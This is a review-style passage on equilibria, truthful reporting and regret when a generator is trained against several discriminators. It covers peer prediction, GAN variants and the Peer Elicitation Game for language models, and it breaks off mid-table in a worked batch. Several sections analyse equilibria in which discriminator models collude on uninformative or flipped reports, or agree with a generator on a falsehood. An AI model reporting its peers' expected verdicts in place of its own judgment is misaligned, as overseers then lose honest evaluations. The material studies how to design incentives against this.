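# Equilibria, truthful reporting and regret when a generator is trained against several discriminators

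## Background: generators, discriminators and the games they play

A generator is a model that produces outputs, and a discriminator is a model that judges them. The names come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make data that another cannot tell from real samples. Language models can fill the same roles. Suppose one model answers exam questions, three others mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and nobody has the answer key. The marks determine the answering model's reward, the marking models receive rewards of their own, and a learning rule keeps adjusting each of the four models to increase its own reward.

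Since each model's reward depends on what the others do, the arrangement is a game: a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. With an answer key, a designer could reward the discriminators for correct judgments. A flat fee needs no key, but Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, points out that people paid this way may rush through the questions without trying to answer accurately. Peer prediction instead rewards each agent by comparing its reports with other agents' reports, and, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains, it doesn't need the ground truth to become available later. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply the idea to language models in their Peer Elicitation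 Game, which has one generator and several discriminators.

But if a marker's reward depends on what other markers write, it may have no reason to report its own judgment. It could instead report its guess of their judgments, or always write the same thing.

### Signals, reports and policies

Kong's definitions, which Chen and colleagues largely adopt, distinguish what a discriminator judges from what it reports. For each answer, a discriminator has a signal, which is its private and possibly mistaken judgment that the answer is correct (1) or incorrect (0). It then submits a report, also 1 or 0. A reporting strategy gives the probability of each report for each signal. With two labels, this is a 2 × 2 table whose rows sum to one.

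The truthful strategy has its 1s on the diagonal, so the report always equals the signal, while the flipped strategy has them off the diagonal. An uninformative strategy, such as always reporting "correct", has two identical rows. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) uses four pure strategies (truthful, flipped, always 1, always 0), and any other table is a random mixture of these. For example, a discriminator that passes on every "correct" signal but changes three in ten "incorrect" signals to "correct" is playing the truthful strategy with probability 0.7 and "always correct" with probability 0.3.

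A policy is the probability distribution that the learning rule changes. The generator's policy assigns probabilities to possible answers. A discriminator's policy assigns probabilities to the two labels, given a question and an answer, for example 0.7 to "correct" and 0.3 to "incorrect". In Chen and colleagues' formula, the policy does not include the signal as a separate variable, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone whether a discriminator is honest. An agent's utility is its expected payment.

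### Honest is not the same as correct

A report is honest if it matches the signal and correct if it matches the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football linesman who wrongly calls a player offside and a referee who passes the call on in good faith, so that the referee's report is honest but incorrect.

Work on language models often uses "truthful" for the second property. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), for example, a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, while an honest model asserts what it thinks is true. In peer prediction, "truthful" describes a strategy of reporting one's signal, which work on language models would call honest. So when Chen and colleagues prove that their payment rewards truthful reporting, the theorem concerns whether the report matches the signal and puts no limit on how often the signal is wrong.

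It is also unclear whether a language model has a signal. *Truthful AI* (2021) left open what beliefs, if any, could be ascribed to systems such as GPT-3. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to find out by asking the model twice, once with a neutral prompt to elicit its belief and once under pressure to deceive. Comparing the pressured statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The game theory assumes a signal, so its conclusions about honesty apply to a given model only if that model has one.

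### A running example

Suppose half of the generator's answers are correct. Each discriminator's signal is right 80% of the time, for correct and incorrect answers alike, and the discriminators' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. Kong similarly assumes that when students grade essays, one student's score does not help predict another's once the essay's true grade is known.

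Both signals are "correct" either when the answer is correct and both discriminators are right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or when the answer is incorrect and both are wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.34. The first signal is "correct" and the second "incorrect" either when the answer is correct and only the second discriminator errs, or when the answer is incorrect and only the first errs. Each case has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the total is 0.16. The other two cells follow by symmetry.

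| | Second signal "correct" | Second signal "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **First signal "correct"** | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| **First signal "incorrect"** | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The signals agree 68% of the time, where two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The extra agreement comes from the truth, although the table doesn't show it, because the discriminators in this example have nothing in common except the answer they are judging. Peer prediction relies on that extra agreement. The table also meets Feng and colleagues' condition that signals be positively correlated, meaning that each cell where the signals agree is larger than each cell where they differ.

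If three such discriminators reported their signals honestly, the majority would be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, compared with 0.5 if all three always reported "correct".

### Equilibrium, dominance and incentive compatibility

Under the simplest peer payment, two discriminators each earn 1 if their reports match and 0 if they differ. The joint table then gives one discriminator's expected payment for each combination of its own strategy (rows) and its partner's (columns).

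| | Partner truthful | Partner flipped | Partner always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| **Flipped** | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **Always "correct"** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy gives that player the highest expected payoff obtainable against the others' strategies. Truthful reporting by both discriminators is an equilibrium under this definition. If one discriminator is truthful, the other expects 0.68 from reporting truthfully, 0.32 from flipping its report and 0.50 from always giving the same report. Mixing these strategies cannot beat truthful reporting, because the expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of theirs.

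Honesty is still not a dominant strategy in this game. A dominant strategy must be at least as good as every other strategy whatever the other players do. If the partner always reports "correct", honesty earns 0.50, while always reporting "correct" as well earns 1.00.

Two discriminators that always report "correct" are therefore also in equilibrium, and they earn more than two honest ones. Nash had already noted that equilibria of the same game can have different payoffs. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, write that in the original form of peer prediction, players may all submit one fixed signal, and the honest equilibrium typically does not earn the most. Two flipping discriminators are also in equilibrium and earn exactly the honest payment of 0.68. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation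 without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows why this tie is hard to break. In a large class of payment schemes designed without knowing how likely each signal is, honest reporting can never earn strictly more than certain equilibria in which the agents agree to swap the labels.

A payment scheme is incentive compatible if each agent does best by truthfully reporting its private information. Chen and colleagues state a weaker version of this condition, in which an agent gains nothing by deviating when all the others are honest. If this holds in expectation, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, and the matching payment satisfies the condition in that sense. It does not satisfy it in every individual case, because a discriminator whose partner happened to have the opposite signal would have earned more by reporting the other label, though it had no way of knowing this. The stronger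 version requires honesty to be a dominant strategy. The matching payment does not satisfy this version, but Chen and colleagues claim that their own payment does.

Under a flat fee, every strategy is trivially dominant because nothing an agent does changes its pay. Kong's definition of a dominantly truthful scheme therefore adds a second condition. If an agent believes that at least one peer with a suitably correlated signal will be honest, honesty must earn the agent strictly more than any strategy other than a relabelling such as the flip.

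### Regret

Equilibrium describes where play could rest and leaves open how learning models would get there. The usual measure of learning is regret. *Online Learning* (2019) traces the concept to work by Savage in 1951 and the name to Milnor in the same year, and credits Hannan with extending it to repeated games in 1957. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the modern definition per round. Summed over all rounds, it reads:

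Regret = total utility of the best single fixed policy in hindsight − total utility obtained

A positive number is a loss. Chen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.

Let a discriminator mark the same answer in three successive rounds and earn 1 whenever its report matches its partner's.

| Round | Partner's report | Own report | Payment | Payment for "correct" | Payment for "incorrect" |
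|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | incorrect | correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The better fixed choice was to choose "correct" in every round, which would have earned 2. The discriminator earned 1, so its regret is 1, or one third per round.

Randomising does not raise the benchmark. A policy that reports "correct" with probability p in every round earns p + (1 − p) + p = 1 + p on average, which is largest at p = 1. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that, in general, some fixed action always does as well as the best fixed distribution over actions. A benchmark that may change its report from round to round is harder to meet, because it would have matched the partner three times, putting the discriminator 2 behind. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), a study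 of language models in repeated decisions, calls this stricter measure dynamic regret.

Both calculations keep the partner's reports fixed. Feng and colleagues define regret for peer prediction in the same way, so the measure does not account for how a learning partner might have reacted to different reports.

An agent is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Such an agent may still make many mistakes. Hartline presents a simple no-regret rule, exponential weights, which gives higher probability to choices that have earned more in the past. For two labels and any payments between 0 and 1, with a learning rate suited to T, its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln 2 / T), which is about 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

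A guarantee this broad requires the learner to randomize. If a learner chooses deterministically, an adversary can set the payments so that the learner earns nothing while some fixed choice earns at least half the maximum. This is one reason the agents in these games use probabilities rather than single verdicts.

Regret compares what an agent earned with what its alternatives would have earned, whether or not its reports are true. If the answer in the three rounds above was wrong and the discriminator's signal was "incorrect" each time, reporting "correct" throughout would have been both dishonest and false, but would still have produced zero regret. Hartline calls no-regret a relaxed notion of rationality, and that rationality is relative to the payment. Chen and colleagues also caution that a regret bound does not imply that an agent's policy converges to the optimal one.

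We want to know three things about training a generator against several discriminators. The first is whether honesty is stable, and whether it remains the best choice when other discriminators are dishonest. The second is how fast the agents learn when each keeps a separate policy for every question. The third is whether a discriminator that learns well, meaning with low regret, ends up reporting its signal.

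## Several discriminators in generative adversarial networks

Much of the theory about training a generator against discriminators comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which mostly produce images. Unlike in the exam example, there is an answer key, because the GAN's trainer knows which samples are real and can therefore reward every judgment by comparing it with the truth.

### The original game

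Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the game with one generator and one discriminator. Let p(x) be the probability of sample x in the real data and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The discriminator outputs D(x), its probability that x is real. It earns log D(x) on a real sample and log(1 − D(x)) on a generated one, so its expected payoff is:

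V = Σ p(x) log D(x) + Σ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

The generator's payoff is −V. For a fixed generator, the discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each x. The derivative of p log D + q log(1 − D) is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D = p / (p + q)

This is the only maximum, because the expression is strictly concave in D.

Now substitute this best discriminator into V and write m for the average of p and q. The result is:

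V = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)

Here KL(a‖b) = Σ a log(a/b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far distribution a is from distribution b. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The generator therefore does best at q = p, where the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample and V = −log 4, about −1.386.

For example, suppose half the real images show A and half show B, while the generator produces A 80% of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.3 = 0.38 for A and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for B, and V rises to −1.285. The generator can reduce V by producing B more often.

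The pair q = p and D = ½ is also a Nash equilibrium. The discriminator is at its best response, and the generator gains nothing by changing q, because a discriminator that always outputs ½ gives V = −log 4 whatever the generator does. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) derives the same solution from the fact that the payoff is linear in q and concave in D. The proof uses Fan's minimax theorem instead of von Neumann's more familiar one, because V can be infinite when D(x) reaches 0 or 1.

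All of this assumes that the generator can produce any distribution and the discriminator can compute any function. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that q changes in small steps. In their experiments, they updated each network once in turn, and they acknowledged that neural networks lack these theoretical guarantees.

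### Why honest probabilities earn the most

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability maximises one's expected score. The logarithmic payoff is proper. If a discriminator assigns probability r to a sample being real and reports d, its expected payoff is r log d + (1 − r) log(1 − d), which is largest at d = r, as derived above.

Some reasonable-looking payoffs lack this property. One example pays the discriminator d on a real sample and 1 − d on a generated one. The table gives the expected payoff under both rules when r = 0.7.

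| Reported probability | Logarithmic payoff | Linear payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| **0.7 (honest)** | **−0.611** | **0.58** |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The linear payoff rewards a discriminator for exaggerating. The Wasserstein GAN, a well-known variant, uses this linear form, as Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) note in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, so its discriminator outputs a score rather than an honest probability.

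Both payoffs require the true label, which the trainer has because each training batch contains some samples from the dataset and some from the generator. Each discriminator's payoff depends only on its own report and the label, so for a given generator, honest probabilities are its best choice whatever the other discriminators do. Two discriminators that always answered "real" would each gain by becoming honest, unlike the pair that always reported "correct" under the matching payment. Without labels, the payment has to be based on the reports themselves, so a discriminator's best choice can depend on what the others report.

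### What more discriminators change in theory

Suppose n discriminators have unlimited capacity, the same data and the same logarithmic payoff. Each has the same unique best response, p/(p + q), so all n values of V are equal. Their average and their maximum, which is the value for the harshest discriminator, are therefore both V. The generator has the same problem as with one discriminator, and its optimum is still q = p.

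The result changes if the discriminators receive different information. For example, the real images might be red circles and blue squares in equal numbers, while the generator picks colour and shape independently, with equal probabilities. Half of its images are then red squares or blue circles, which never occur in the data. But half the images are red in both sets, so a discriminator that receives only the colour honestly reports a probability of ½ that an image is real. A discriminator that receives only the shape does the same. Neither discriminator nor the generator can improve, so this is an equilibrium with honest discriminators in which half the output is wrong.

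The generator's optimum can also change when the discriminators have different training data. *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data* (2019) considers discriminators trained at separate sites and uses, for each sample, the highest probability of "real" that any of them gives. The generator's optimal distribution is then proportional to the highest probability that any site's data give to the sample. If one site has 90% A and 10% B and another has 50% of each, the highest values are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so the generator should produce 64% A. Pooling the two sites equally would give 70%.

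### Several limited discriminators

Real discriminators are networks of limited size that never quite reach their optimum, so even discriminators with the same objective can differ. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016) used these differences to speed up training. In its method, GMAN, each discriminator maximises its own V, and the generator minimises a combination of the n values.

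One option is to train the generator against the discriminator with the highest V. This is like training one discriminator from several random starting points and keeping the best result. But a discriminator that is far ahead of the generator rejects nearly everything, and its feedback shows which samples to avoid but not which would be better. Durugkar and colleagues therefore also tried weighted averages, with weights proportional to exp(λV). At λ = 0 this is the plain average, and as λ grows it approaches the maximum. Under the plain average, the generator's training signal vanishes on a sample only when every discriminator classifies it as generated with certainty. In one version, GMAN*, the generator adjusts λ and receives a small bonus for making the game harder.

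On handwritten digits, using more discriminators roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach a steady state and made training less variable across five runs. Durugkar and colleagues also devised a score that tests each generator against the other models' discriminators. GMAN* scored highest at 0.127, followed by the plain average (0.007), the maximum (−0.034) and a single discriminator (−0.122). Some of the pairwise differences behind these totals were smaller than their standard deviations, so the ranking is less certain than the speed-up.

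They also give a reason not to want the ideal equilibrium. Because the training set is finite, training networks of unlimited capacity would produce a generator that copies the training samples exactly. They argue that several limited discriminators, each with a different approximation of the data, may together give a better idea of the true distribution.

### Opposite goals and penalties for agreement

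Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave two discriminators opposite goals. Their method, D2GAN, is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. D₁ gives high scores to real samples and D₂ gives high scores to generated ones. Scores can be any positive number. The discriminators maximise the following objective, which the generator minimises:

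α E_p[log D₁] − E_q[D₁] − E_p[D₂] + β E_q[log D₂]

E_p and E_q are averages over real and generated samples, and α and β are weights between 0 and 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives D₁ = αp/q and D₂ = βq/p. With these discriminators, the generator's loss is a constant plus α KL(p‖q) + β KL(q‖p), which is smallest when q = p. The proof again assumes unlimited capacity.

The product of the two ideal discriminators' scores is αβ for every sample, so the ideal D₂ adds no information to the ideal D₁. D2GAN also leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but it changes the penalty for deviating from it, as the example with equal numbers of A and B shows.

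| Generator's output | Original GAN: KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 99.9% A, 0.1% B | 0.42 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

As B disappears from the output, the original penalty levels off at 0.43, while KL(p‖q) grows without limit. But according to *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025), a generator trained on KL(p‖q) alone tends to produce unusual samples that lie between the kinds found in the real data. D2GAN therefore combines KL(p‖q) with KL(q‖p).

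Nguyen and colleagues tested mode coverage on images made of three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. D2GAN produced all 1,000, compared with an average of 628 for the original GAN and 955.5 for the best alternative, although they took the other methods' figures from earlier papers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, D2GAN had an Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, of 7.15. A standard convolutional GAN scored 6.40, and a method using an autoencoder scored 7.72.

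The discriminators in D2GAN do not affect each other's payoffs. *DuelGAN* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives two discriminators the same goal and links their payoffs. Each earns the original GAN payoff plus β times a "duel" term. For D₁, this term is its score on a sample when D₂'s label is treated as the true one, minus α times a similar score in which D₁ and D₂ label two unrelated samples. Discriminators that label everything real agree just as much on unrelated samples as on the same one, so at α = 1 their agreement earns nothing. The duel term is close to peer prediction because it compares reports without using the true labels, but it only supplements a payoff that does use them.

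Even as a supplement, the reward for agreement shifts a discriminator's best report away from the honest probability, by an amount that depends on the other discriminator. For a sample that is real with probability 0.9, with α = 0 and β = 0.5, Wei and colleagues' formula for the best discriminator gives 0.92 if the other discriminator always calls the sample real. If the other calls it real half the time, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.125)/1.25 = 0.82.

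The proofs cover only special cases of the method. The theorem that q = p is the generator's optimum requires α = 0, which removes the penalty for agreement, and requires the other discriminator's verdicts to be random, with either equally likely. The convergence theorem requires β = 0, which removes the duel and leaves two copies of the original game. Another theorem shows that an inaccurate second discriminator does not change the best response to the duel term, but it requires α = 1 and that the second discriminator's two error rates sum to less than one. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues raised α from zero to at most 0.3 and β from zero to at most 0.5, then returned both to about zero, so the equilibrium results describe the end of training better than the middle.

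In practice, DuelGAN did well on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, its Fréchet Inception distance from the real images was 21.55, compared with 27.38 for D2GAN (lower is better). On STL-10, a more varied set of photographs, DuelGAN's distance was 51.37 and D2GAN's was 54.12, but another method had a reported distance of 36.19.

### Conflicting objectives

In *HydraGAN*, DeSmet and Cook (2021) used discriminators whose goals cannot all be met. They wanted synthetic personal records that look real but do not reveal a sensitive attribute such as age. One discriminator scores realism, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from the rest of the record. The generator's loss favours records on which that prediction fails. Since the attribute is easy to predict in the real records, copying the real distribution is no longer the goal.

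HydraGAN's results were a compromise between realism and privacy. On electrical-grid data, it scored 0.83 for realism, and classifiers predicted the sensitive attribute with an error of 0.46, where a higher error means better privacy. An earlier privacy method, PPGAN, produced more realistic data (0.95) but protected the attribute less well (an error of 0.13). Another privacy method, PATE-GAN, had the highest error (1.00) and the lowest realism (0.00).

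DeSmet and Cook recognise that a game with several discriminators may never settle, so they add the other discriminators' losses to each discriminator's own. They define an equilibrium locally, as a point where no player can improve its result by more than a small amount ε by changing its weights within a given distance. They argue that if the generator and one discriminator are at such a point, all the other discriminators are too, because every discriminator has the same summed loss.

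This does not follow. For a fixed generator, the sum for two discriminators has the form V₁(D₁) + V₂(D₂). Choosing the best D₁ places no restriction on D₂, which could still be far from its own optimum. Adding V₂ to D₁'s payoff does not change D₁'s best choice, because D₁ does not affect V₂. The derivation also varies the generator at the step where it needs to vary the discriminator. The conclusion holds if every discriminator is already at its optimum, but that is what the argument was supposed to establish. DeSmet and Cook say in their introduction that they formally verify that the algorithm will reach an equilibrium between all the agents. The argument supports at most the weaker claim in their conclusion, that the algorithm can reach an equilibrium if one exists.

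### Pure and mixed equilibria

In a pure equilibrium, each player uses one fixed strategy, which in a GAN means one fixed network. The original GAN has a pure equilibrium because its generator can choose any distribution. A pure equilibrium may not exist when the networks have limited capacity, and Arora and colleagues give a simple example.

The real data consist of three equally likely points, evenly spaced around a circle. The generator can produce only one point, at an angle of its choice. The discriminator also chooses an angle and gives a score of exp(−10d²) to a point at angular distance d from that angle. The discriminator's payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of the generated point.

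Wherever the generator puts its point, the discriminator can choose the angle of the real point farthest from it. The real data then score at least 1/3 on average, while the generated point scores less than 0.001. But the generator can move its point to any angle the discriminator chooses and score 1. One of them always has a reason to move, so no pure equilibrium exists.

A mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose their strategies at random, solves the problem. The generator chooses each of the three real points with probability 1/3, so its output has the same distribution as the data and every discriminator earns zero. The discriminator chooses its angle uniformly around the circle, so every point has the same expected score and the generator cannot gain by moving.

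Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. For several discriminators with different payoffs, Nash's theorem guarantees one if the game is finite. Computers store each weight with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of settings and the theorem applies. But the equilibrium might randomise over an enormous number of networks.

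Arora and colleagues show that a mixture of a moderate number of generators is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's parameter count divided by ε². Their proof assumes bounded payoffs, networks that respond smoothly to changes in weights and inputs, and generators that can produce a distribution concentrated near any chosen point. They also show how to build the mixture into one larger network with an extra layer, which gives an approximate pure equilibrium. They leave open whether the convolutional networks used in practice have such an equilibrium.

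A mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with about as many parameters as the mixture reached 7.34, so the gain did not come from size alone.

An equilibrium between limited networks can still be a poor outcome. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with a limited number of parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full data distribution from a fixed set of samples whose size is roughly the parameter count divided by ε². If a generator has memorised that many images, the discriminator may do little better than guess, even if the real distribution is far more varied. More training examples do not help, because the discriminator is limited by its capacity.

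Training may also fail to find an equilibrium that exists. In a second version of the circle example, the generator has three points and could match the data exactly, but alternating best responses can keep all three together and move them from one real point to another forever.

### An existence proof for language models

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. A process reward model labels each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, which makes it a discriminator. The generator takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and tries to introduce an error that the reward model will miss.

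The reward model earns 1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. An algorithm supplies the true label by comparing the step with a reference solution. The generator earns 1 if the reward model labels its error "correct", 0 if the reward model detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct after the change. The two players' payoffs do not add up to a constant, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply.

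Juneja and colleagues use a theorem by Glicksberg from 1952 instead. It guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the players' strategy sets are compact and their utilities are continuous. The proof checks the conditions as follows:

1. The vocabulary is finite and steps have a maximum length, so the generator has a finite number of possible outputs. The reward model has two.
2. A policy is a list of probabilities that sum to one. The set of all such lists is non-empty, closed and bounded, which makes it compact. It is also convex, since an average of two policies is a policy.
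3. Expected reward is a finite sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so it changes continuously with the policies. The utilities also include a penalty for moving away from the initial model and a bonus for randomness, and these are continuous as well, as long as the initial model gives every output some probability.

A mixed equilibrium could require a player to choose at random among several policies, but the player can use the average policy instead. Its expected reward is the same, and the penalty and bonus are at least as favourable. Glicksberg's theorem allows any finite number of players, so a mixed equilibrium still exists when more discriminators with continuous utilities are added.

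The equilibrium is a set of probability distributions, but training changes network weights. Juneja and colleagues state that there may be no single set of weights that produces the equilibrium policies, and that gradient training may not find such weights even if they exist. They do not claim to have found the equilibrium. Their method raised accuracy on mathematical benchmarks by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier reward model. This gain is evidence that the training was useful, but it does not show that training reached equilibrium.

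They give a convergence theorem for an idealised version of the game. The penalty and bonus make each player's utility strongly concave in its own policy, and from this they infer that the game has a unique equilibrium to which suitable algorithms converge quickly. But strong concavity for each player does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1 and receive 2xy − x²/2 and 2xy − y²/2. Each utility is strongly concave in the player's own number, but (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) are all equilibria. The inference also requires the penalty and bonus to be strong compared with the players' influence on each other.

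Glicksberg's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the reward models report honestly in it. In Juneja and colleagues' game, the incentive for honesty comes from the true labels. A reward model that assigns probability r to a step being correct has expected utility 2r − 1 from the label "correct" and 1 − 2r from "incorrect", so its best report is the label it rates more probable. If the labelling algorithm makes systematic mistakes, the reward model gets higher utility by predicting those mistakes than by labelling the steps correctly. If the trainer removed the labels and rewarded two reward models for matching each other, the policy sets would still be compact and the utilities still continuous, so the theorem would still guarantee an equilibrium. However, two models that label every step "correct" would then be in equilibrium.

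## The Peer Elicitation Game step by step

The Peer Elicitation Game (PEG) uses no true labels, so it needs another incentive for honesty. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had already described a game without labels for one generator and one discriminator. PEG keeps much of that design but rewards the discriminators differently.

### The consensus game

There are two ways to ask a language model about a fact. One can ask for an answer, or one can show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. The results often conflict. A model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace and then, when shown the answer "Chicago", call it incorrect. Jacob and colleagues wanted to reconcile the two, and they did it with the following game:

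1. A random draw sets a target, "correct" or "incorrect", with equal probability. Only the generator sees it.
2. The generator chooses an answer from a fixed list of candidates.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the target.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let π_G(y | v) be the generator's probability of giving answer y under target v, and π_D(v | y) the discriminator's probability of guessing v after seeing y. Both players then have the same expected payoff:

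u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y)

The target instructs the generator to give a correct or an incorrect answer, but the payoff doesn't depend on whether an answer given under the target "correct" is true. The players can therefore do well by agreeing on a falsehood. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, the generator answers "Nairobi" when the target is "correct" and "Honolulu" when it is "incorrect", and the discriminator labels Nairobi correct and Honolulu incorrect. Every guess matches the target, so both players earn 1, the maximum. If the discriminator alone switched to the true labels, its payoff would fall to 0.

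The game also has an equilibrium in which the players communicate nothing. If the generator ignores the target and the discriminator always guesses "correct", both earn ½ and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Chen and colleagues use this weakness to motivate PEG. They point out that when the generator gives a false answer under the target "correct", the discriminator can get a higher reward for endorsing it than for honestly labelling it incorrect. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025) raise a similar concern in *From Self-Check to Consensus*, where they argue that self-reflection and debate between models often put consistency ahead of accuracy.

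### What the penalty prevents

The criticism is right about the payoff for agreement alone, but Jacob and colleagues also subtract a penalty of λ KL(π‖π⁰) from each player's utility, where π⁰ is the player's initial policy and λ sets the penalty's strength. Both initial policies come from the same language model. The generator's initial policy also gives less weight to answers that the model is about as likely to give when asked for an incorrect answer as when asked for a correct one.

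The players then learn by repeatedly adjusting their policies with a no-regret algorithm called piKL. Jacob and colleagues state that each player's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations. When play settles, the generator's policy satisfies

π_G(y | v) ∝ π⁰_G(y | v) exp(π_D(v | y) / 2λ)

and the discriminator's policy has the same form with the roles exchanged. In the experiments λ was 0.1, so the exponent lies between 0 and 5. Agreement can therefore change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148.

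To see how much protection this gives, suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates. We say a policy "favours Honolulu at 90%" if it pairs Honolulu with "correct" and Nairobi with "incorrect", each with probability 0.9. If both players start from equally strong policies, solving the two equations with λ = 0.1 gives these results.

| Both initial policies favour | Learning leads to | Other equilibria |
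|---|---|---|
| Honolulu at 90% | Honolulu at 99.9% | None |
| Honolulu at 70% | Honolulu at 99.7% | Nairobi at 64% and at 98% |
| Nairobi at 70% | Nairobi at 99.7% | Honolulu at 64% and at 98% |
| Nairobi at 90% | Nairobi at 99.9% | None |

If the language model starts out about 86% or more confident of the truth, the penalty eliminates the false equilibrium. At 70%, the false equilibrium still exists, but learning that starts from the initial policies does not reach it. If the model instead starts with a misconception, the game makes it nearly certain of that misconception, and when its initial confidence in the misconception is 90%, the truth is no longer an equilibrium.

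This is consistent with the aim of Jacob and colleagues, who wanted predictions that are coherent and stay as close as possible to the model's original behaviour. Staying close helps when the original behaviour contains more truth than error, and their results suggest that it often does. On several benchmarks, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters using this method outperformed a LLaMA model with 65 billion and Google's PaLM with 540 billion.

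### One round of PEG

Chen and colleagues keep the targets but use n discriminators, whose payments depend on each other's reports and not on guessing the target. A round with K questions goes as follows:

1. The generator receives each question x_k with a target v_k, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". It draws an answer y_k from its policy π_G(y | x, v). In the experiments, the prompt ends with "Answer:" for one target and "Incorrect Answer:" for the other.
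2. Each discriminator i sees the question and the answer but not the target. It draws a report r_ik, again 1 or 0, from its policy π_i(r | x, y).
3. The system splits the K questions into two groups. For every pair of discriminators i and j, it makes a 2 × 2 table for each group, M₁ and M₂, counting how often the pair gave each combination of reports. These tables determine the payments.
4. Each discriminator updates its policy by mirror descent to increase its expected payment.
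5. A majority vote of the discriminators gives each answer a consensus label v̂_k.
6. The generator earns 1 for each answer whose consensus label matches its target, and it updates its policy by mirror descent too.

The discriminator's utility is

u_i = E[ Σ_{j≠i} det(M₁^ij) det(M₂^ij) ]

and the generator's utility on question k is

u_G = E[ 1(v_k = v̂_k) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table is the product of the two cells where the reports agree minus the product of the two cells where they differ. Chen and colleagues describe the vote as a consensus among "high-confidence" discriminators, but their formula gives every discriminator one equal vote.

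Chen and colleagues published these definitions in a preprint in May 2025 and presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The conference abstract differs from the preprint's only in calling the discriminators' rewards "utilities".

### A worked batch

The experiments used three discriminators and batches of eight questions. The table shows an invented batch of this size, with discriminators A, B and C. Questions 1 to 4 form one group and questions 5 to 8 the other.

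| Question | Target | Truth | A | B | C | Majority | Generator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
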